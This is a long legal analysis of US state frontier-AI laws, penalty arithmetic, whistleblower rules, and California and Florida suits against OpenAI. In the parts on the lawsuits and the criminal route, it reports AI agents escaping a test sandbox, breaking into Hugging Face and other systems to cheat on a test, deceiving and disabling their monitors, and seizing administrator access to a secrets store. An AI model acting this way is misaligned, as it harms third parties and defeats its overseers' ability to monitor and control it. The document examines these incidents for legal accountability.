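California's clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's section 1427, as published by the New York State Senate, uses nearly the same words but sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, has the same maximum penalties as New York's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

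| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| **Who can seek a penalty** | Only the attorney general | The attorney general | Only the attorney general |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for subsequent ones |
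| **Private suits** | None for breaches of the safety duties; employees can sue over retaliation | The act creates none | None for penalties |

Some web pages give much higher maximum penalties, probably because they rely on earlier versions of the bills. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. New York's legislature passed caps of $10 million and $30 million, then lowered them in a deal with the governor.

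As of early December 2026, no court was known to have imposed a penalty under any of these laws. New York and Illinois could not yet seek one. California could, but its November suit against OpenAI relied on older, general laws, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Which breaches carry a penalty

California and New York can penalize a large developer for the same four violations: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident as required, and failing to comply with its own framework. Only the last concerns what a developer does rather than what it discloses. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) omits this violation from its summary of California's penalties.

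California requires every frontier developer to report incidents and publish transparency reports, but its penalty clause applies only to *large* frontier developers. The attorney general would need another statute to penalize a smaller developer that illegally hid an incident.

The laws overlap so heavily that a single failure could violate all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will operate in all of them. But California allows 15 days for an ordinary incident report and Illinois only 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). In Illinois, developers must also send the report to the attorney general, who enforces the law. In California, it goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which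 may pass it on but doesn't have to.

It can be harder to settle whether an incident was reportable than whether the report was late. SB 53 excludes some evaluations, but only under the incident category based on deception, and only if they were "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated this exclusion when it said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so the attorney general could argue that deceiving OpenAI's monitors was a different behavior that the exclusion doesn't cover. That alone would not make the incident reportable.

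People harmed by a model can't sue for these penalties. New York's act states that it creates no private right of action, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which excludes local prosecutors as well as private parties. Injured people can still bring any claims they have under older law, such as negligence.

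Two other California bills concern outside checks on AI. The 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers a defence against injury claims if a private body designated by the state had certified their model. That defence would not help against an SB 53 penalty, which requires no injury. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. It would affect a developer's liability mainly by producing better evidence.

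### When a company's own promises become law

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so breaking a commitment that was voluntary in 2025 can bring a penalty of up to $1 million in 2026. The law's good-faith exception covers false statements but not failures to follow the framework. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework therefore has no express defence, although the court must set the penalty according to the severity of the violation.

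This gives developers a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one company promises not to allow any model that passes a certain hacking test onto its internal network until a named safeguard is working. Another promises to apply "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk". An investigator can check the first promise against access logs. To prove a breach of the second, the state would have to show that no reasonable reading of "appropriate" covered what the company did. The company that writes the more careful, specific promise takes on more legal risk, even if both behave identically.

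SB 53 does little to prevent vague frameworks. A framework must cover all ten required topics, but it only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each one, and the developer chooses its own danger thresholds. Because the developer has 30 days to publish a changed framework, it can amend the framework to drop a safeguard, release the model, and then publish and explain the change a few weeks later.

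KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development as they approached certain red lines. This is consistent with the theory about vague drafting but does little to confirm it, because competition could explain the change just as well as fear of penalties.

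Illinois will add independent audits in 2028. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration* describes these as checks on whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The audits will make broken commitments easier to find, but companies will pass more easily if their commitments are loosely worded. A duty written into the statute would avoid this problem. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI proposed such a duty in August 2026, asking California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security.

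### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 depended on the disputed wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under the framework. The company wasn't certain that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out.

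The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It argued that OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk but apparently released it without the special safeguards the framework required for such models. Those safeguards were meant to stop models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called this "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little: a company adopts a plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it.

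OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Its position depends on a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High-cybersecurity model needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for models with that capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

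The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 53, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

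OpenAI's own system card contains evidence both for and against the model's autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. In simulated network attacks, it found signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But when the security firm Irregular gave the model multi-stage attack scenarios under realistic constraints, it solved none of them. OpenAI seems more confident in its conclusion than this evidence justifies, though the evidence doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

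If the Midas Project's reading were right, the card would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had met the requirement anyway. The company monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks.

A court would therefore concentrate on what the framework required on 5 February. Courts usually read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act liberally, but has no rule for interpreting a framework that a private company wrote for itself.

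If the note in the system card changed what the framework required, the 30-day deadline applied, but if it only explained what the framework had always meant, there was no deadline. OpenAI presented the note as an explanation and promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December it had announced no case over the release. Investigations of this kind are normally confidential, so the lack of an announcement doesn't clear OpenAI. It has also left other developers without guidance on how leniently the office will interpret an ambiguous framework.

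### Counting violations

One release that broke one promise is most naturally read as a single violation, which the statute caps at $1 million. Nolan's article put the possible penalty in the millions of dollars, depending partly on how long the breach lasted, but the statute doesn't mention duration. To exceed $1 million, the state has to establish more than one violation, and none of the penalty provisions defines "violation".

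Consider a large developer whose framework omits three of the ten required topics and stays online in that state for 60 days. The developer also reports one critical safety incident 10 days late and another 20 days late. The maximum penalty depends on what a court counts:

| What counts as one violation | Violations | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deficient framework only, because the company did eventually report | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
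| Each type of breach | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Each document and each incident | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each missing topic and each incident | 5 | $5 million | $13 million |
| Each day of each breach | 90 | $90 million | $268 million |

The third reading, which counts one violation per document and per incident, fits the text best. Both clauses use the singular, referring to "a compliant document" and "an incident". The first reading is weak because a developer must report an incident "as required", and the requirement includes the deadline. Neither clause contains daily penalty language, which counts against the daily reading, since legislatures know how to write such penalties, as Congress did for violations of FTC orders. A prosecutor could still cite the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally.

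New York's figures also depend on what "subsequent" means. The table treats any violation after the first as subsequent, even if all of them appear in the same lawsuit. The word could instead mean a violation committed after a court has penalized the company. The cap for every violation in a first lawsuit would then be $1 million, and New York's totals would match California's.

One act can also break more than one rule. A framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the company promised in its framework to report incidents on time, each late report would breach the framework as well as the reporting rule. Counting each late report under both rules would raise the third reading's total from three violations to five, or $5 million in California. The clause leaves unclear whether a court may count the same delay twice.

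False statements could produce the largest number of violations. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted violations of the false-advertising law by the number of people who received the misrepresentations. A false safety claim on a popular website might have millions of readers. A court would probably hesitate to apply that method to a statute whose cap per violation is 400 times the advertising law's $2,500, but an attorney general could use the precedent as leverage in negotiations.

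All these totals are maximums. Even if a court accepted a daily count, it could award a small amount for each day, because the penalty must reflect the severity of the violation. It is unclear whether even the maximum penalties would deter a company of OpenAI's size.

### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 gives special protection to staff who manage safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. It also bars the developer from using a contract to prevent such reports.

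Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and every quarter they must show the reports and responses to their officers and directors, except those that accuse the officer or director personally. This creates a record of who knew what, which would be useful in any later case because a director who had received a warning could not easily claim that nobody had told the board.

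An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the rules of proof favour the employee. Under the act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the employee must first show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary protection while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other staff from speaking up.

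The whistleblower section of California's new frontier AI law names injunctions and attorneys' fees as remedies, but states that these add to the remedies under all other state laws. An employee can therefore also bring a claim under Labor Code section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, which allows damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) leaves out these damages when it describes the available relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees.

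SB 53 also expressly preserves that older statute for employees who report violations of the act but fall outside the special protection. An engineer who reports that the company has broken its framework may therefore be protected. Protection is weaker for reporting something alarming that breaks no rule, which is more likely when the framework is vague. The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's special protections when it amended the bill.

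### Federal attempts to override the state laws

States can enforce their frontier AI laws only as long as federal law permits it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, meaning that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

Congress has so far declined to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged state regulation and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, found it absurd for the federal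 government to do nothing while telling states to do nothing too. He thought his law would make a good national standard.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute. To override one, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. But a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before any final judgment. Faegre Drinker reported that Colorado's governor signed a much narrower version of the state's AI law on 14 May 2026, after federal litigation. The episode shows that a state may choose to narrow its law when it is challenged in court. It doesn't show that a challenge to a frontier AI statute would succeed, because Colorado's original law mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems.

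California could keep a role even under a new federal reporting rule. If the rule is at least as strict as the state's, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow it instead. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53.

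## Civil suits under consumer protection and nuisance law

Every American state has a consumer protection law that its attorney general can enforce against almost any business, regardless of how much computing power it uses to train models. Many attorneys general can also sue to end a public nuisance. In 2026 states used these older laws to sue OpenAI. California's suit was the first a state filed specifically over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

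The *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, issued by Attorney General Rob Bonta's office, describes the state's Unfair Competition Law as intentionally broad. It also warns companies that they could be liable under ordinary injury law if they use AI negligently.

### The two claims in *California v. OpenAI*

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs the business. The state also named 100 "Does", placeholders that let it add other people or companies later. No court had ruled on the state's allegations when it filed the suit.

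The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. It also cites section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorized public officers "abate", or end, a public nuisance.

The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. "Fraudulent" is much broader here than in criminal law, because the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. He claims that the company actually broke its own internal policies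 and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

A practice can be "unfair" even if nobody lied about it, and the alleged testing of dangerous models without adequate safeguards fits that category best. Because the law also covers "unlawful" practices, a breach of almost any other statute breaks this one too. According to IBTimes UK, one allegation in the claim is that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without authorization. That could fall under California's computer crime statute, although its main offences require someone to act knowingly.

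The nuisance claim concerns the danger that the testing creates for everyone else. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents in the complaint, involving the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one case, agents allegedly gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its own passwords and keys. OpenAI has also warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

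Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He is also asking for the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* described the money as damages, but damages compensate a victim for a loss, and Hugging Face would have to sue for them itself.

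OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the suit singled out the company, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He also said OpenAI had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" and notes that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. NPR reported that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the attack "felt very weird and unprecedented", in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Courts usually ask whether a company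 could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, which favours the state. The Australian intrusion happened earlier, in June, but it helps show what OpenAI should have expected only if the company knew about it in time.

### Why California may have preferred older law

The complaint's caption and introduction don't mention SB 53, and neither do the press accounts of the two claims. The differences between the laws suggest several reasons for the choice.

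| | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the state must prove** | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | One of four listed breaches by a large developer |
| **State of mind** | None for a misleading statement | Often negligence or knowledge of the hazard | A reasonable false statement made in good faith is exempt |
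| **Money** | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus repayment and loss of profits | The cost of ending the nuisance | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **Court orders** | Injunction | Order to end the nuisance | None mentioned in the penalty clause |

In a suit under SB 53, OpenAI could invoke the act's good-faith exception, a defence that is much less useful under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta would also find it harder to rely on SB 53's reporting duty, because a state official had already testified that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the reporting threshold. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't mention injunctions, and the main purpose of the suit seems to be to change how OpenAI tests its models.

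The state could still bring SB 53 into the case if it found evidence that OpenAI had broken its published safety framework. It could try to plead the breach as an "unlawful" practice, or ask to add a separate SB 53 claim. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies comes close to alleging such a breach only if those policies were part of the published framework.

### What happens when a company doesn't answer a subpoena

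Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and sent OpenAI a subpoena later that month, according to Mint. IBTimes UK reports a subpoena in October. The complaint refers to "subpoenas", so the state may have sent more than one.

The state says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and refused to provide details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. NPR reported a further allegation that OpenAI had discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Pusateri denied that the company had stonewalled and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times.

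OpenAI told the state about the more than 80 losses of control, but the number means little without dates, affected systems and a definition of losing control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, published in September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The two figures presumably count very different things.

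If a company responds poorly to an investigative subpoena, California's attorney general can ask a superior court to order compliance, but he can't fine the company for its response. The company can object that the subpoena is too broad, or that it demands trade secrets or confidential legal advice. The judge then decides whether the investigation is within the attorney general's powers and whether the records are reasonably relevant to it. A company that disobeys an order to comply risks punishment for contempt of court.

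The other option is to sue on the evidence already available, as Bonta did. Both sides can then use discovery to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. If a party refuses to cooperate, the judge can make it pay costs or treat a disputed fact as proved, and in extreme cases decide the case against it. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". That accounting may never become public if the case settles first.

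Discovery also has limits. If OpenAI's lawyers directed its internal investigation, their communications will probably stay confidential, although the company can't hide the underlying facts by telling them to a lawyer. Records can also be lost or deleted, and fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records, Myrow reported. A company that destroys relevant evidence once it expects litigation risks court sanctions.

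### How a safety promise becomes a deceptive statement

A deception case depends on what an ordinary reader would have understood from OpenAI's words. As with safety frameworks, precise claims are the easiest to check. For example, network records could disprove a claim that OpenAI tests its models in an isolated environment. But courts often dismiss a company's claim that it takes safety seriously as "puffery", or boasting.

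The Associated Press reported that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure alone doesn't prove that an earlier claim about monitoring was false. The state needs to show that the weakness already existed when OpenAI made the claim, but it doesn't need to show that OpenAI knew about it.

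OpenAI could argue that its safety posts contributed to a public debate, which the First Amendment protects much more strongly than advertising. Nike tried this defence when a Californian accused it of lying about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that Nike's factual statements about its own operations were commercial speech, even though the company had made some of them in press releases and letters. The decision helps Bonta more with posts that reassured ChatGPT's customers than with a research paper or testimony to lawmakers, where OpenAI was less clearly trying to sell anything.

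The state could also challenge OpenAI's newer promises. Mint reported that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If the company was withholding incidents of the kind the framework covers, the state could call that promise deceptive. OpenAI would answer that publishing reports is different from giving an investigator everything he asks for.

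The same reasoning applies to the accord on responsible AI development that major AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. NPR describes it as nonbinding, so an attorney general can't enforce it directly. But a company that told customers it was complying with the accord would be making a factual claim, which would be deceptive if untrue. The FTC used this theory in dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, voluntary programs for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States.

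A signature alone would be weaker evidence, because it is mainly a promise about the future. A company that signs sincerely but later changes its mind hasn't necessarily lied. The state would need evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it let the public believe it was still keeping the promise after it had stopped. The accord can't explain misleading statements about the Hugging Face tests, because the companies signed it more than two months after the attack.

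### Public right and causation

California law requires a public nuisance to affect a community or a considerable number of people at the same time. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack injured only one company, and that dozens of intrusions are separate private injuries. Bonta answers that the testing threatens "any computer or network connected to the internet".

California's lead paint litigation gives him some support. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The court treated housing as an essential community resource, like water or electricity, even though people live in private homes. A secure internet seems at least as much a shared resource as a house. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, almost two decades after the litigation began.

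Courts elsewhere have been less receptive to nuisance claims. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers. It refused to extend nuisance law to the making and selling of lawful products, partly because it saw no clear limit to the resulting liability. A California court doesn't have to follow that decision, but it may share the concern. If inadequately contained AI testing is a public nuisance, much careless software engineering could be one too.

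The harm in the lead paint case was also more obvious, because lead had poisoned children. The confirmed damage from OpenAI's agents is modest, and Bonta relies heavily on harm they might do to power grids, hospitals and banks. Courts can order a defendant to end a dangerous condition before it causes harm, but they want good evidence that the danger is real and continuing. OpenAI's new safeguards will therefore be part of its defence, and the state will need evidence of how the company tests models now, as well as what it did in July.

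Causation is easier to prove here than in most nuisance cases against manufacturers. Paint and opioids reached their victims through builders, doctors and pharmacists, while OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own tests. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable and whether better safeguards would have prevented it. It might also argue that AB 316 doesn't apply when the state is the plaintiff, because the statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff".

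The state can win penalties for misleading statements without linking them to the attack. To make OpenAI surrender profits, it must link those profits to the misconduct, and the amount will be hard to calculate because internal tests don't bring in revenue. The state could argue that OpenAI saved money on safeguards, or released products earlier than a careful company would have.

### What $2,500 per violation could add up to

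If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two named defendants together. Counting each of the 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack would raise the combined total to $3.5 million, but even that would be a negligible amount for OpenAI.

Misleading statements could lead to far larger penalties. If a million Californians read one false safety claim and a court counted each reader as a violation, as in *Jayhill*, the encyclopedia case, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Later courts have counted violations in other ways, depending on the facts. A trial court counted by the day when it imposed about $6.8 million in penalties on the online retailer Overstock for misleading price comparisons.

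Johnson & Johnson's surgical mesh case is probably the better warning for OpenAI. A California trial court counted about 275,000 deceptive marketing communications and fined the company $1,250 for each, for a total of about $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court reduced this to $302 million because the state hadn't proved what sales representatives said in some conversations. To reach a similar total against OpenAI, Bonta would have to show which statements were misleading and roughly how many times the company delivered them.

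The court must also consider how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was, how long it lasted, and what the defendant can afford. It can award much less than $2,500 per violation, and would have to if counting one violation per reader produced an absurd or unconstitutionally excessive total.

### Florida's suit and the other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The suit grew out of a review of the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. The review also led to a criminal investigation. The suit contains ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and names five OpenAI entities, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT was not responsible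 for the shooting.

The suit also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold him personally liable for alleged "reckless and willful conduct". Florida will probably have to show that Altman took part in the deceptive practices, or that he knew about them and had the power to stop them, because being in charge isn't normally enough for personal liability. Florida's consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation counts as willful if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was deceptive.

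On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) listed six requests. The most drastic would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. The others would bar it from:

- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
- collecting data from children under 13 without proper notice;
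- misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
- claiming that ChatGPT has human attributes;
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

Uthmeier used OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. The motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It also cites Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. Uthmeier wrote that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the injunction, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). That overstates their position. Pusateri said the company wanted rules for the whole industry, which isn't the same as agreeing that one state should stop one company. Still, a judge who reads Christiano's statement will find it hard to conclude that Uthmeier invented the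 danger.

OpenAI had tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. The state judge had not yet ruled on the injunction when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* in late September. By then OpenAI had voluntarily paused training of its most capable models. The pause makes an emergency order look less urgent, but it doesn't give Florida the outside approval it wants before training resumes.

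By the time California sued, at least eight states had suits pending against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, the Associated Press reported. The states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into the chatbot and would keep improving it. These suits rely on similar consumer laws but concern a product on the market, so the states can point to specific users and the answers they received. California has to persuade a court to apply the same kind of law to research that customers never see.

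### Whether a judge can supervise model testing

An injunction has to be clear enough for the company to know what would violate it. An order to test models "safely" would be too vague, while an order to cut test systems off from the open internet would be much easier to enforce. But precise orders can go out of date within months. An order to install monitoring might also achieve little, because OpenAI could comply and still lose control of a model if agents disabled their own monitoring, which the October disclosure showed they could do.

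A judge could deal with this by ordering a specific result and appointing an expert to check it. The order might bar agents from reaching outside systems without permission and let the expert inspect logs and test the barriers. The expert would need access to some of OpenAI's most closely guarded systems, and someone would have to settle technical disputes quickly enough for research to continue. Courts have supervised prisons, schools and polluted sites this way for years, often slowly and at considerable expense.

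Florida's request to require approval before any model development would go much further, creating something close to a licensing system for one company without legislation specifying who grants approval or what standard a model must meet. Tom's Hardware also noted that the provision Uthmeier cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", while OpenAI is based in California. An order about how ChatGPT interacts with children in Florida would avoid most of these difficulties.

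California has a clear advantage because its courts have direct authority over OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. But an order would bind only OpenAI and those acting with it. Anthropic and Meta, which have disclosed intrusions by their own systems, would not have to change their practices unless the state sued them too, though they might do so to avoid a suit.

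## The criminal route

A civil suit can cost a company money and change how it tests its models, but only a criminal case can end in a conviction or send executives to prison. By late 2026, no prosecutor was known to have charged a frontier developer over anything its models had done, but two states had opened criminal investigations and several members of Congress had proposed new offences.

### How a company commits a crime

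A company has no mind of its own, so American courts attribute its employees' state of mind to it. Under the Supreme Court's 1909 decision in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*, a company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and intends, at least in part, to benefit the company. This applies even if the employee is junior or disobeying instructions. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels for the actions of a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon. Against his superiors' instructions, he had threatened to stop buying from suppliers who wouldn't pay into a fund for attracting conventions.

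An autonomous model doesn't fit this rule because an "AI agent" isn't a legal agent, meaning a person who agrees to act for someone else. The *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of case law that American courts often follow, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession attached if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026). Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston likewise wrote that OpenAI would be liable for an employee who did the same thing (Khaleej Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, 2026). Criminal liability is less certain than these comparisons suggest, because the agents broke in to find the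 answers to OpenAI's own test. If an employee hacked another company to cheat on OpenAI's exam, OpenAI could argue that he was deceiving the company, not trying to benefit it.

A prosecutor therefore has to find a crime that a person at OpenAI committed. If no single person knew enough, the prosecutor could try to combine what several employees knew. An appeals court accepted this "collective knowledge" theory in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. Against OpenAI, a prosecutor would combine what one team saw in May with the July decision to resume testing. But combining people's knowledge doesn't create an intention that none of them had, and courts have been wary of using the theory to prove intent.

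### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of the federal criminal code. It applies to "whoever" commits one of its offences, which includes people and companies but not software. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' work, points out that this wording could make it hard to convict even a criminal gang that deployed an autonomous AI system, because the prosecutor would have to show that the gang, rather than the AI, accessed the computer.

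| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| **(a)(2)** | Intentional access without permission, which obtains information | The agents obtained data and credentials, but no person is known to have intended the access |
| **(a)(3)** | Intentional access without permission to a non-public federal government computer | Does not apply, because Hugging Face is a private company |
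| **(a)(4)** | Knowing access without permission, with intent to defraud, which furthers the fraud and obtains something of value | The agents were trying to cheat on a test, so the victim of any deception was OpenAI |
| **(a)(5)(A)** | Knowingly sending code or commands, and intentionally causing damage | OpenAI's staff started the test, but nothing suggests that they wanted to damage anything |
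| **(a)(5)(B)** | Intentional access without permission, which recklessly causes damage | Staff may have been reckless, but the access is still a problem |
| **(a)(5)(C)** | Intentional access without permission, which causes damage and loss | No state of mind is needed for the damage, but the access is again a problem |

The CFAA's other offences cover national defence secrets, trafficking in passwords and extortion, and have no obvious connection to the case.

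The recklessness offence in (a)(5)(B) has attracted the most attention. Mondaq (2026) published the fullest argument for using it. On that argument, a company takes a known risk if it gives a very capable model the task of exploiting software, deliberately disables its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet. OpenAI did roughly this. Its test environment had one link to the outside, through a third party's software, in which the models found a flaw on 9 July. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a jury could reasonably find that here.

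But in this offence, "recklessly" applies only to the damage. The defendant must also have accessed the computer *intentionally*. The argument proves recklessness but not intent, because running a test carelessly isn't the same as intending to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Damage might also be hard to prove. The CFAA defines it as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and courts disagree about whether copying data counts. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, but the agents took about 17,000 actions in under two days, so investigators may find that some of those actions altered or disabled an internal system.

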